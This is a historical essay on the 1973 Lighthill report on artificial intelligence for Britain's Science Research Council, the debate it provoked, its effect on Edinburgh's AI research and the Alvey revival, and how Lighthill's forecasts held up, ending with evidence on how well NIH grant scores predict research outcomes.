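If the National Science Foundation had granted Pierce's request, part of the money would have gone into machine-readable text. Linguists would have wanted the text to write grammars, and it would have been just as useful to anyone who later tried to work without grammars. A funder who cannot tell which approach will succeed can still pay for data, tests and other material that several approaches need.

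## The British review of artificial intelligence, 1971 to 1973

The SRC helped build British AI research before it asked for a review. In the 1960s it gave a large grant towards a new Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh University. The department's director, Donald Michie, had worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, at the same time as the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had become interested in human memory, and the psychologist Richard Gregory moved there from Cambridge in 1967. According to Bushell, the department soon had trouble over administrative work and access to computers. Gregory left in 1970, and the university considered giving Longuet-Higgins's group a separate department.

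Edinburgh also wanted a PDP-10, the computer that most American AI researchers used. In his reply to Lighthill, Michie said the main reason was software. American laboratories had written their programming languages and programs for this machine, and nothing comparable ran on British ones. He wrote that using general scientific software instead would be like physicists borrowing a particle accelerator because they were short of fusion equipment. He found it embarrassing that Britain had to import a computer and proposed that it develop its own AI software by the late 1970s, but researchers would first need a PDP-10 to design that software.

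A department in difficulties was therefore asking Brian Flowers, the SRC's chairman, for an expensive foreign machine. He turned to Lighthill, who was new to AI but had experience managing and judging research. As Agar recounts, Lighthill had founded the study of aerodynamic noise with a 1952 paper and had later directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre. In 1966 he and Frank Jones of the electronics company Mullard had written a minority report for a panel reviewing Culham, Britain's fusion laboratory.

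### Thirty-nine days of work

Lighthill worked on the study for thirty-nine days over two months and charged £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in total. Agar found these figures in Lighthill's papers, along with his letters. Lighthill wrote to Michie on 16 February 1972 and, two days later, to Alan Cook, who was about to leave Edinburgh for a chair at Cambridge. Agar suggests that Cook's departure allowed him to be especially frank about Edinburgh.

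Lighthill listed fifty people whose writings, letters or conversation had informed the survey. Michie objected that Lighthill had only read the work of the leading Americans on the list, including McCarthy and Marvin Minsky of MIT, and had not asked for their opinions. This fits Agar's evidence, since the thirteen people he names from Lighthill's list of outside contacts all worked in Britain. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one, so Lighthill was judging a worldwide field after talking mainly to a small part of it. Michie also implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robotics experiments.

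Agar found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. According to Bushell, the steer was quite strong and was connected with worries about the cost of American computers. This doesn't make Lighthill's argument wrong, but readers who took his conclusions for an outsider's unprompted verdict gave them too much weight.

Agar finds a deeper motive in Lighthill's career-long view that the best research was closely tied to solving practical problems. In the early 1960s he told applied mathematicians that a successful school needed close contact with the places that used its results, and in 1977 he was still lecturing on the gap between examination questions and real problems. A reviewer with these views was likely to be unsympathetic to research on intelligence for its own sake, so the council may not have needed to push him hard.

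The same views should have made Lighthill friendlier to Edinburgh than he was. Agar cites a study by James Fleck, who described Michie as favouring large projects with possible industrial uses. Michie had also helped launch a company to sell software for POP-2, a programming language developed in his department. Agar wonders whether Lighthill knew about this or set it aside.

### The three categories

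Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A, for advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading print, translating languages, proving theorems or assembling products. Category C, for computer-based research on the central nervous system, covered models of the brain and mind that scientists could compare with experimental data. Lighthill thought both had clear aims and some respectable results. He also thought each belonged in other fields, A in computer science and control engineering, and C in neurobiology and psychology.

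The letter B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean a device that mimics human abilities without replacing people in any useful work. The category included machines that coordinated an artificial eye and hand, programs that played chess, and Winograd's program that conversed about blocks on an imaginary table.

This scheme resembles a diagram that Agar found in Michie's 1964 pilot study of university computing for the SRC. The diagram was a dumbbell with "Advanced Computer Science and Automation" (A) at one end and "Computer-based CNS Research" (C) at the other. The bar joining them was marked with a question mark, and Michie called it a bridge or "channel of communication". The two schemes are so similar that Agar thinks Lighthill must have based his on Michie's, directly or indirectly.

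On Michie's map, the bridge was a channel between two subjects, and his own subject, machine intelligence, was inside A. Lighthill instead made the bridge a category of research, B, and put work there that had no obvious application in A or C. As Michie complained, this placed computer chess in B and a parcel-packing robot in A.

Lighthill's definition made it almost impossible for B to succeed. If a robot did something useful, it belonged to A, and if it helped to explain human behaviour, it belonged to C. Lighthill expected the better robots to move into A or C over the next twenty-five years, which would leave B with whatever had not yet succeeded. In December 1973 a correspondent named Rutovitz proposed a vehicle that American engineers were planning for Mars as a practical example of B, but Lighthill had already assigned exploration of hostile environments to A. *Lighthill 17 years on*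 (Lam, 1990), a reassessment by a former civil servant, notes that the classification fitted Lighthill's broad conclusions "elegantly and conveniently". Lam still thought that Lighthill had probably been right more often than wrong.

Winograd's program was the hardest to classify under Lighthill's scheme. Lighthill admired it and agreed that it counted as a robot, but decided that its main contribution was in category C, to the psychology of language. Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, answered that Winograd had drawn on ten years of earlier work in category B, including the programming languages he used. Sutherland also complained that Lighthill named so few people in category B that nobody could tell whose achievements he was counting there.

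### The case against category B

Lighthill refused to write a summary because he thought the survey would be valuable only to people who read all of it. Put into steps, his argument runs as follows:

1. A and C have different aims, and each has more in common with its neighbouring subjects than with the other.
2. AI is therefore one field only if B links them, and the main justification for B is what it contributes to A and C.
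3. After twenty-five years, programs in B work only in narrow domains, and only when their programmers have supplied a great deal of human knowledge. General-purpose programs have always disappointed.
4. The underlying cause is the combinatorial explosion. Faster computers do little to overcome it, and heuristics get round it only by drawing on human experience of the particular problem.
5. A general-purpose program is therefore as remote as ever, B is failing as a bridge, and AI is not a coherent field.

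Sutherland replied to Lighthill's report in August 1972. Longuet-Higgins, Michie and Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, then commented on both texts. The SRC published all five contributions in April 1973 in *Artificial intelligence* (Lighthill, Sutherland et al., 1973).

The fourth step matters most for a funder. If Lighthill was right about the combinatorial explosion, there was reason to expect that more time and bigger computers would not help, whereas a record of disappointment alone might only mean that a subject is hard and needs more time.

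### Counting positions in chess

Chess shows how hard the combinatorial explosion is to avoid. If a player always has 35 moves to choose from, a program that looks six turns ahead, counting each player's move as one turn, has 1,838,265,625 positions to consider. This total counts a position again each time a different order of moves leads to it.

Programmers could already skip most of these with alpha-beta pruning, which Michie listed in his reply among the field's existing methods. Suppose a program has calculated that one of its moves leads to at least an even game. It then examines another move and finds that the opponent's first reply wins a piece. The program can skip the other 34 replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. This pruning never changes the program's final choice.

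The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves, and is greatest when it tries the best one first every time. It then only has to show that its chosen move guarantees a certain score and that the opponent can prevent a higher one. To show the first over six turns, it follows one move on each of its own three turns and all 35 on each of the opponent's three, reaching 35 × 35 × 35 = 42,875 final positions. To show the second, it follows all 35 moves on each of its own turns and one on each of the opponent's, reaching another 42,875. One position belongs to both groups, so the program must examine at least 85,749 final positions.

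| Turns ahead | All positions | Fewest possible with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2,251,875,390,625 | 3,001,249 |

At six turns, pruning can reduce the work by a factor of about 21,000. A program could look twelve turns ahead with roughly twice the work of a full six-turn search. But the work still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 35 for every two extra turns. No program reaches the minimum in practice, because a program that always knew the best move would not need to search.

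To look much further ahead, a program has to ignore moves that merely seem poor. If it keeps only seven of the 35 moves at each turn, six turns produce 117,649 positions even without pruning. But it will miss any winning line that starts with a move it has discarded.

Lighthill defined the combinatorial explosion as growth in the number of ways of grouping the items in a knowledge base as the base gets larger. There are 161,700 ways to choose three facts from 100, and about 166 million ways to choose three from 1,000, so ten times as many facts give about a thousand times as many combinations. He therefore doubted that anyone could extend Winograd's method to a much wider subject, since a large computer was only just sufficient for a slow conversation about a table of blocks.

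### What the explosion rules out

Given these numbers, computers cannot solve hard problems by examining every possibility, and faster computers alone would help little. Some researchers in the 1950s and early 1960s had hoped that a computer could prove difficult theorems by applying the general procedures of mathematical logic. Lighthill was right that the combinatorial explosion had prevented this, and he reported that the people most involved now said so themselves.

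Lighthill's conclusion depended on a stronger claim, that researchers would find no general way of choosing which possibilities to examine. He could not establish this by arithmetic. People play chess and hold conversations without considering billions of alternatives, so some method of choosing exists, although in 1972 nobody could say when a program might have it. Sutherland called Lighthill's doubts about heuristics and large knowledge bases almost "an act of faith", because nobody could yet know how far such systems would go. Sutherland's own belief that progress was speeding up had the same weakness.

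The combinatorial explosion also fails to separate B from the work that Lighthill approved of, because he blamed it for failures in theorem proving and speech recognition, which he had put in A. His speech example is doubtful. Comparing a spoken word with 1,000 stored words takes only a hundred times as much work as comparing it with ten, and the number of possibilities explodes only when a program must recognise whole strings of words. In Lighthill's own evidence, programs did well when they contained detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. His best example was Dendral, which worked out the likely structures of a chemical from measurements of its fragments. This evidence is a good reason to prefer specialised programs for practical use, but it doesn't show that research on general methods should stop.

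In his 1974 review of the published volume, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic was by definition a device for reducing it. He admitted that some researchers had briefly expected too much from general heuristics for theorem proving.

Lighthill understood "heuristic" differently, as a store of human experience. So he thought a program that needed heuristics got its intelligence from people, and he called this a serious setback for the more extreme versions of AI. Sutherland thought this objection was irrelevant, because one aim of basic AI was to learn how to write knowledge down in a form that a program could use. McCarthy added that most AI researchers believed they had to solve this problem before they could make much progress on programs that acquire knowledge for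 themselves.

Needham broadly agreed with Lighthill, but noted that the survey hardly touched on whether any general principles govern the use of heuristics. He knew of one, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael about searching for the shortest route. For each partial route, the program adds the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance left, and always extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimates are never too high, the first complete route it picks is the shortest. A program looking for the shortest road from Cambridge to Edinburgh can use straight-line distances as its estimates, and will never explore the roads in Cornwall. The estimate depends on the subject, as Lighthill would have expected, but the guarantee holds for any subject. Needham doubted that there were many more such principles.

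Lighthill also made a mistake about chess. He wrote that a program's intelligence lay in the formula its programmers had written for scoring positions, and that the computer contributed little more than speed. According to McCarthy, the first chess programmers had made the same assumption until experiments showed that programs usually went wrong because they had not examined the right line of play, not because they had misjudged the position at the end of it. In the example above, the choice of which seven moves to keep matters more than the scoring. McCarthy rightly took the finding as evidence that experiments with games taught researchers something, but Lighthill's broader observation still holds, because programmers had also written the rules for selecting moves.

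### Research with aims of its own

The strongest objections in the replies were to the second step, the assumption that work in B had to justify itself by serving A and C. Sutherland proposed that B should stand for "basic". He wrote that its aim was to investigate the mechanisms that could produce intelligent behaviour and find the general principles behind them, and that Lighthill had given no reason why this was not a worthwhile science. McCarthy likewise thought the scheme left out AI's main activity, the study of information and problem solving apart from any application or brain. Chess, for instance, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors.

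Michie drew a comparison from Lighthill's own field, fluid dynamics. The bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels. Michie argued that robots, like wind tunnels, were test equipment, in their case for theories of intelligence. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature* that February, Michie (1973) gave the goal of the subject as a systematic theory of intelligent processes, wherever they are found. In his reply to Lighthill, he conceded that this theory was still at a "primitive stage".

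Even Longuet-Higgins, who sided with Lighthill on most points, had some sympathy with Sutherland here. Longuet-Higgins believed AI's main scientific value lay in what it revealed about human thought, and his reply introduced the term "cognitive science" for such work. He criticised Lighthill for paying more attention to the brain's hardware than to its software. But he also thought there was room for research on problems that recur across the subject, such as how people instantly combine a wide range of knowledge to interpret a landscape or read an aunt's handwriting.

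Needham saw little middle ground between studying people and making useful machines, unless researchers wanted machines to do "complicated and useless things". But he thought it would be disastrous to conclude that AI as a whole deserved no support. In his view, the label covered activities too varied for anyone to have a sensible policy on it, favourable or unfavourable.

A science with its own aims still has to show that it is making progress, and the defence of B was weaker on this point. Sutherland's best evidence was work on interpreting pictures. Researchers had once tried to recognise objects by matching them against templates. When they gave programs images from real cameras, the programs missed some edges and detected others that did not exist. A better program used its knowledge of solid shapes to work out where an edge should be, then went back to the image to look for it. Sutherland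 argued that only machines with direct input from the world would reveal such difficulties, because people who prepare the input by hand solve them without noticing. This is a good scientific case for robotics, and Lighthill had not discussed it.

Sutherland concluded from this work that a program cannot interpret complex input in a fixed sequence of steps, for example by finishing a sentence's grammar before starting on its meaning. He called this a recent insight of AI. Needham replied that he had met the idea sixteen years earlier in work on language, and that it was not new even then. He thought people were wrong to dismiss machine translation as intellectually worthless just because the technology had failed, since its researchers had studied exact procedures, the mixing of grammar with meaning, and shortcuts for searching large dictionaries.

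The contributors also disagreed about how much credit AI research deserved for programming techniques. Lighthill had praised the programming languages developed for AI. Michie listed AI's contributions to other fields, including a feature of the widely used language ALGOL 60 that McCarthy had suggested. Needham thought AI researchers had mostly packaged existing techniques attractively. McCarthy accepted much of this, and wrote that most of the ideas that had spread from AI to other fields could have arisen without it.

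McCarthy also criticized his own field, writing that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and published it without explaining how the program worked or what others could learn from it. He cited a newsletter that printed the results of a computer chess tournament as though the players were human, without analyzing why a program had missed the right move. He also regretted that the inventors of new general methods had published predictions that failed. He judged AI moderately successful, with solid progress perhaps faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical sciences.

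Lighthill gave failed predictions more weight than Sutherland did. In 1972 "able and respected scientists" had written to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Sutherland rightly called such forecasts irrelevant to the merit of the results. But a council deciding what to fund next relies partly on researchers' own estimates of what they can do, and their past forecasts are evidence of how far to trust those estimates.

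### The field and the British groups

The SRC had to decide on grants in Britain, but the published survey was of limited help because Lighthill had removed all his specific comments on British research. Readers could argue about AI in general, but not about his assessment of the groups whose funding was at stake.

Sutherland defended basic AI but was scathing about British work in it. He wrote that little of the work was first-class, that much of it was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, and that the country's one postgraduate course, at Edinburgh, did not capture the essence of the subject. He thought it would be a mistake to spend a large sum, such as £1 million, straight away. He wanted Britain first to send good young researchers to the United States, attract some Americans in return and provide a PDP-10, because visitors and returning students could not continue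 their work without one. The SRC should then give generous support for five to seven years to anyone in Britain who could make a real contribution. He also suggested a single panel to fund basic AI, formal linguistics and psychological research on thought and language.

Michie rejected this assessment, but said that as the founder of the longest-established group he was the wrong person to answer it, and referred readers to a favourable report by Nilsson. Sutherland was not neutral either, since he worked at Sussex, Edinburgh's main rival. But his reply gave the council an option that Lighthill's survey did not. The council could accept that the field was worth supporting, doubt that the existing groups were good enough, and pay to train better ones.

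### The debate

Lighthill wanted scientists to disagree openly. He wrote that where military agencies paid for research, scientists tended to avoid criticizing one another in the hope of more money for everybody, and that a poorer country such as Britain could not afford this. His critics did disagree openly. Nilsson and ten other American researchers wrote to Flowers in May 1973, so the council heard from American specialists, but only after it had published the survey.

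The BBC filmed the debate at the Royal Institution in June 1973, according to *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017), by AIAI, University of Edinburgh. Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and Gregory, with the chemist George Porter in the chair. The programme's title referred to the general-purpose robot, a narrower subject than the survey's. The broadcast's listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, gives as background an old prediction that by 2000 robots would compete with people across a wide range of activities. This narrower focus suited Lighthill, because the prediction was easy to doubt even for someone who thought research on problem solving was worth funding.

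McCarthy's notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), are in SAILDART, an online archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. He planned to argue that he only had to show that there were real questions about intellectual mechanisms and that experiments could help answer them. He noted that human-level machines might take a long time, and asked why anyone should declare failure after twenty-five years. He defended work on chess by quoting a Soviet colleague who called it the fruit fly of AI, and by asking whether Lighthill would do genetics on elephants. He thought the British groups were doing well considering their weak computers. He also conceded that the public had a legitimate complaint, because too many experimenters were satisfied when a machine did something new and did not try to build a theory.

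McCarthy also responded to Lighthill's speculation in the survey that men built robots to make up for being unable to bear children. He wrote that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist assess AI.

Lighthill offered his survey as a "highly personal view" for council members to set beside specialist reports. Lam doubted that committees use such documents this way. While serving on a government research board, he was also called for jury duty, and found that the two groups behaved alike. Their members were honest and well-meaning but slow to form a view, and grateful to anyone who offered a strong one, which the group then sharpened and adopted. Lam thought this was how Lighthill's survey came to have a far greater effect than its text justified, especially on the great majority who had never read it.

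## British AI after the Lighthill report, and its forecasts checked

In June 1972, a month before Lighthill finished his survey, the SRC's Computing Science Committee reviewed British computing research and named machine intelligence as one of three long-range subjects that deserved more support. Michie (1990), in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, points out that the council endorsed and published this review, whereas Lighthill's survey was a personal commission from the chairman, Brian Flowers, and never formally went to the council. Michie was still angry about losing his main project, but Lighthill also wrote that the chairman had commissioned the survey, and he listed the committee's review as separate advice. The committee's review gives a rough idea of what British AI could have expected without Lighthill.

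### What stopped and what continued

The clearest loss was Edinburgh's robot, Freddy II. It had a camera and a hand, and could pick the parts of a toy model out of a heap and assemble them. If some parts hid others, it rearranged the heap until it could identify them. Michie dates the end of the project to February 1973, two months before the SRC published the survey. Yet Lighthill had written that automatic factory assembly might be one of the most promising kinds of advanced automation, and had approvingly cited a £40 million Japanese programme for it. Michie recalls that Lighthill asked to see the robot in 1972 but did not want to see it run or hear the project's leaders explain it.

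Some of the work continued after the report. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) dates the robot Freddy II to 1973–1976, and the robot's team published a full description of it in 1975. Some of the team then designed RAPT, a language in which a programmer describes how objects should fit together instead of specifying each movement of the robot's arm. Michie says that most of the AI researchers who lost their jobs went abroad, the most gifted first, but he gives no numbers.

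The best available figure is from Williams and colleagues, who call the years after 1973 a lean time and count four academic staff in Edinburgh's AI department by 1979. They do not give the number for 1973, so the size of the fall is unknown. Part of the fall was a transfer within the university. Howe, who began running the department in 1977, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin left in 1979 to join the theory group in computer science.

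The small department did some of its most influential work in these years. David Warren developed Edinburgh's version of Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Alan Bundy's group used it to write MECHO, which solved school mechanics problems stated in English and was the largest Prolog program of its time. Edinburgh's AI groups had previously taught only postgraduates, but the department began an undergraduate course in 1974–75 and a joint degree with linguistics in 1982.

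Sussex gained from Edinburgh's troubles when Longuet-Higgins moved there in 1974. *AI at Essex University* (1974) describes a computing department with 28 teaching staff, but these included specialists in compilers and numerical analysis, so the figure is not a count of AI researchers. The department also had a PDP-10, the American computer that Edinburgh had wanted, so at least one British group had the standard machine for AI research.

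British AI was already concentrated at Edinburgh and Sussex, so the popular claim that the government ended support for AI in all but two or three universities makes the cut sound broader than it was. The SRC also kept funding some AI research. In July 1979 an education minister told the House of Commons that the council regularly assessed its support for AI research and had just begun to review the part relevant to robotics (Hansard, 1979). Howe's description of a massive, decade-long loss of confidence in AI among British academics is probably more accurate. All these accounts lack the annual grant totals that would settle the matter.

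### The quarrels within Edinburgh

Edinburgh's AI department was in trouble before Lighthill was involved. Howe, who took over Gregory's group in 1970, writes that the founders disagreed from the start about the aims of the research. Michie wanted principles for designing intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted to understand the mind. When Gregory left, the university reorganised the department as a school of several smaller departments under a steering committee, but the tension continued. Howe says the SRC called in Lighthill because it had heard about the discord.

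The university then held its own inquiry, and in 1974 a committee under Norman Feather recommended keeping AI research but closing the school. The university created a single AI department and a separate unit for Michie, and Longuet-Higgins chose to leave. Other departments may have welcomed the changes. The historian James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, found that they had heavy teaching loads and resented the AI groups' publicity and freedom to do research.

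Lighthill wrote his survey in 1972, so it cannot have caused Gregory's departure in 1970. The 1974 reorganisation was mainly an attempt to end an old quarrel, though the survey weakened Michie's position in that quarrel. Lighthill is easier to blame for the end of the robot project and the shortage of new money, because the SRC's own committee had recommended an increase in funding.

Michie disputes that anything needed curing. He asks, "Where was the sickness?" and points out that his department alone listed nearly 80 papers, books and theses for 1968 to 1973. But a productive department can still be unhappy, and Howe, who was also there, describes both its achievements and its discord.

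Sussex is a partial comparison, since it depended on the same council but did not have Edinburgh's quarrels. It did not decline, which suggests that the survey was not fatal to AI in general. But Lighthill had approved of research linked to psychology, in which Sussex was strong, so the survey may have done Sussex less harm.

### The reversal of 1982 and the Alvey programme

British officials changed their minds about AI mainly because of Japan. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason, based mainly on Prolog-style logic programming. British ministers worried about being left behind. A few expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem, had also become commercially useful. Howe credits expert systems with ending the damage from Lighthill's survey, while Lam gives most of the credit to Japan.

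In September 1982 a research meeting called by the Science and Engineering Research Council, the SRC's successor, drew up plans for "intelligent knowledge-based systems". In October the council received a review of British AI by Roger Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer. Their recommendations included a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Neither was an obvious opponent of Lighthill, who had thanked both in his survey, and Needham had broadly agreed with its conclusions in 1973.

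Lighthill defended himself in a letter to the council's chairman, John Kingman, on 17 November. He wrote that Edinburgh's internal difficulties had driven out Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, and that his report had allowed the university to reorganise, with the main work going well and Michie in effect "on the sidelines". He suggested that Kingman ask the university's principal to confirm this. The work on Prolog and automated reasoning supports Lighthill's claim that AI at Edinburgh had flourished, but the staff of four and a review that called for many more people and better equipment do not support it.

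The Alvey programme started in 1983 and was worth about £350 million over five years, with about £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. It covered computing in general, so AI received only part of the money. Georghiou, one of the researchers at Manchester and Sussex universities who evaluated the programme, confirms in *To every thing there is a season* (2018) that the government conceived it as a response to Japan's strength in computer science.

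The effect at Edinburgh was immediate. The department's academic staff grew from four to fifteen. A new institute for applying AI in industry opened in July 1983, and within ten years it had about twenty technical staff and a turnover of nearly £1 million. From 1984 Alvey also funded five years of work on continuous speech recognition, the kind of research Lighthill had called a waste of money.

Michie thought Lighthill's influence survived even this revival. He noted that Alvey officials avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and paid for "knowledge-based systems" instead. Some good work fitted under the new name, but machine learning, in which programs improve from examples, did not fit easily. Machine learning was Michie's own subject, so he may have felt its neglect more strongly than others did, and the speech research shows that Alvey did not keep to a narrow definition. If Michie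 was right, Lighthill's report did its most lasting damage to machine learning, which later became the most important branch of AI.

The official assessment of the knowledge-based part of the programme counted the growth of academic AI research by an estimated 150 to 200 professional staff as a gain. Lam objected that the assessment had listed only means, and asked where the useful products were. A programme meant to rebuild a field after a decade of neglect almost had to start with such means, but Lam's question was fair to ask of a government that had justified the money on grounds of industrial competition.

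### The forecasts

Lighthill looked ahead twenty-five years, to about 1997, and refused to speculate beyond the end of the century. Some claims in the table describe the state of the art in 1972, which he used as a guide to what would follow.

| Lighthill's claim in 1972 | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are making good progress with printed characters | Scanners that turn printed pages into text went on sale | By 1990 |
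| Recognition of handwriting appears "completely out of reach" | Japanese systems read clearly written characters; neural networks read the amounts on millions of American bank cheques a day | By 1990; late 1990s |
| Large spending on recognising ordinary speech has been "wholly wasted" | Harpy understood connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary; software for continuous dictation went on sale to the public | 1976; 1997 |
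| Programs can learn from many speakers only for a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits | Programs trained on many speakers recognised 1,000 words from new ones | Late 1980s |
| Versatile, commercially valuable machine translation has poor prospects | European Commission staff used Systran for almost 1,500 texts a month | 1993 |
| Theorem proving will advance by studying how mathematicians work | A general-purpose logic program proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s; AI settled famous open problems | 1996; 2026 |
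| The 1970s are the wrong decade to start applied work on tutors that use natural language | No practical tutor of this kind appeared; chat programs began to explain most school subjects | 1970s and 1980s; from 2022 |
| Chess masters easily beat the best programs, and learning does not apply to chess at present | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion; AlphaZero learned from games against itself and beat a leading conventional program | 1997; 2017 |
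| Factory assembly is among the most promising applications | Robots and computer-controlled machines spread through manufacturing | By 1990 |
| Predictions of an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s, and of machines beyond human intelligence by 2000, are not credible | Neither appeared; general-purpose language models followed | By 2000; from 2022 |
| AI will split into separate specialisms, each tied to its own application | Specialised programs dominated, and then one general method took over most applications | 1980s; from the 2010s |

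Lighthill was most accurate on the largest question. He doubted that machines would reach human-scale intelligence in the 1980s, and a council that had planned for it would have been badly wrong. His advice about computer tutors was also good, because building one in 1972 would have required a program that could discuss a whole school subject, when a large computer could barely discuss a table of blocks. Edinburgh's researchers tried something more modest. They had children learn mathematics by programming a small motorised cart, and a company later sold more than 1,000 of the carts to schools.

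Lighthill's verdict on speech was right about products, since nobody sold a system for ordinary speech until the 1990s, but wrong about the research. The money spent on speech produced search methods and recordings that later systems needed. Calling a project "wasted" means judging everything that might ever come of it, and Lighthill did so before most of the results had appeared.

Lighthill's doubts about handwriting recognition held up for about twenty years. In 1990 Lam still found them mostly justified, with exceptions such as checking signatures. A few years later, programs were reading cheques using a neural network that Yann LeCun's group at AT&T had trained on many thousands of examples, rather than rules about the shapes of letters and numbers.

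### Mathematics in 2026

Lighthill thought computers were excellent at mathematical calculation, including the search for counterexamples, but he believed attempts to prove theorems by general logical procedures had failed. He expected progress from closer study of how mathematicians find proofs. Bundy's group at Edinburgh later followed roughly this course, writing plans that described the usual structure of a proof and guided a program's search for one.

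AI has since gone much further by a different route. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder (May 2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI, as Quanta Magazine (November 2026) reports in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

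In July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is a long-standing claim in algebra about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that a person can check the example very quickly, but that brute force would have been most unlikely to find it. In his division, Lighthill counted the search for counterexamples as work for a fast calculator, but the difficulty here was choosing where to look, which a machine managed to do.

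### Right about the decade, wrong about the direction

Lighthill's advice was good for a funder who wanted useful programs by 1985. He had said that programs succeed when they contain detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject, and the successful expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s did. The computer maker DEC, for example, spent nearly ten years building XCON and related programs, which used between 20,000 and 30,000 rules to choose the parts for its customers' machines.

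Lighthill expected each application of AI to keep drawing closer to its own industry or science and further from the rest of AI. By the 2020s the same kind of neural network, trained on different data, could read handwriting, transcribe speech, translate and play chess, and a single language model could do several of these jobs. The general methods that he had put in category B and expected to decline had become the centre of the field.

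The first reason for this is that programs came to acquire most of their knowledge from examples, which Lighthill could hardly have foreseen. He assumed that people had to supply it. Michie explained in 1990 why this limited expert systems. A skilled typist can type the alphabet in seconds, but needs several minutes to mark the letters on a diagram of a blank keyboard, and makes mistakes. Experts in medicine or engineering often can't describe their skill either, because practice has made it automatic, so programmers who interviewed them got incomplete rules. Michie preferred to collect the experts' decisions and have a program work out rules that reproduced them. He reported that a German company had built a system of more than 30,000 rules for Siemens in this way.

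Lighthill knew of the early work on learning. In the early 1960s Michie had built a machine from matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. In 1969 David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Longuet-Higgins published a simple neural network that learned to link pairs of patterns, and Lighthill thanked all three in his survey. He saw some value in neural network research as brain science, but did not consider that it might become a technology. In the years after the survey, Longuet-Higgins supervised the doctoral thesis of Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. It would have taken an extraordinary guess in 1972 to identify neural networks as the future of AI.

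The second reason is computing power. If the computing that a given sum buys doubles every two years, it grows about 33 million times in fifty years. Lighthill was right that, because of the combinatorial explosion, this does little for a program that searches blindly. In chess, with 35 moves to choose from at each turn, it lets a program search not quite five turns further ahead, or nearly ten with perfect pruning. Learning benefits much more, because the computation needed to train a network rises roughly in proportion to the size of the network multiplied by the number of examples. The same increase is enough to train a network 5,800 times as large on 5,800 times as much text.

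### Later verdicts

In a 1986 interview with *Machine Intelligence News*, Lighthill said that AI had developed very much as he had forecast. He also described his purpose as "damping down the enthusiasm" for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists, which goes further than anything in the survey. Michie replied that AI consisted of the overlap between the two fields.

In *The Knowledge Engineering Review* in 1990, Lam went through Lighthill's survey subject by subject and concluded that Lighthill had probably been right more often than wrong. Lam thought Lighthill had been right about exaggerated claims, right that specialised programs would do better than general ones, and right to place Winograd's program in the study of language. But machine translation had turned out better than Lighthill expected. He had also underestimated how much expert knowledge and clever programming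 could reduce a search, and had been too unwilling to treat AI as one field.

Lam added that the survey could not have made its forecasts come true, because AI research was going on worldwide. Michie called this beside the point for the British researchers who had lost their jobs. Both were right, because Lam was judging the forecasts and Michie was judging the advice. A forecaster can be accurate about a field for twenty years and still give a funder bad advice if the country has to rebuild its research groups when the field recovers.

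Lam's 1990 verdict has held up about as well as the survey. He could not see machines coming close to the brain's ability to organise itself, and agreed with Lighthill that respect for the brain should restrain predictions about AI. He also thought a real breakthrough in translation was far away and would need programs that probe the deep structure of sentences. In the same year, the IBM group published its statistical translation method, which used no grammar.

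## How well expert reviewers predict the value of research

Lighthill and ALPAC each judged one field once. Two cases are too few to tell whether a reviewer was biased, unlucky or attempting something that experts generally do badly. Grant applications offer far more evidence, because funders have scored hundreds of thousands of them and researchers have since compared the scores with the results.

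Much of this evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of working scientists score the applications, and the NIH converts each score into a percentile. An application at the 10th percentile scored worse than about 10 percent of those the same committee reviewed that year, so lower percentiles are better.

### What the scores predict

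The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) counted the papers, citations and patents that followed 137,215 grants the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same committee had scored in the same year, and controlled for the applicant's earlier papers, grants, experience and institution. A score ten points worse was still associated with 7 percent fewer papers, 15 percent fewer citations, 14 percent fewer patents, and 22 percent fewer papers among the most cited 0.1 percent of their year. The reviewers apparently saw something in the applications that the applicants' past work did not show.

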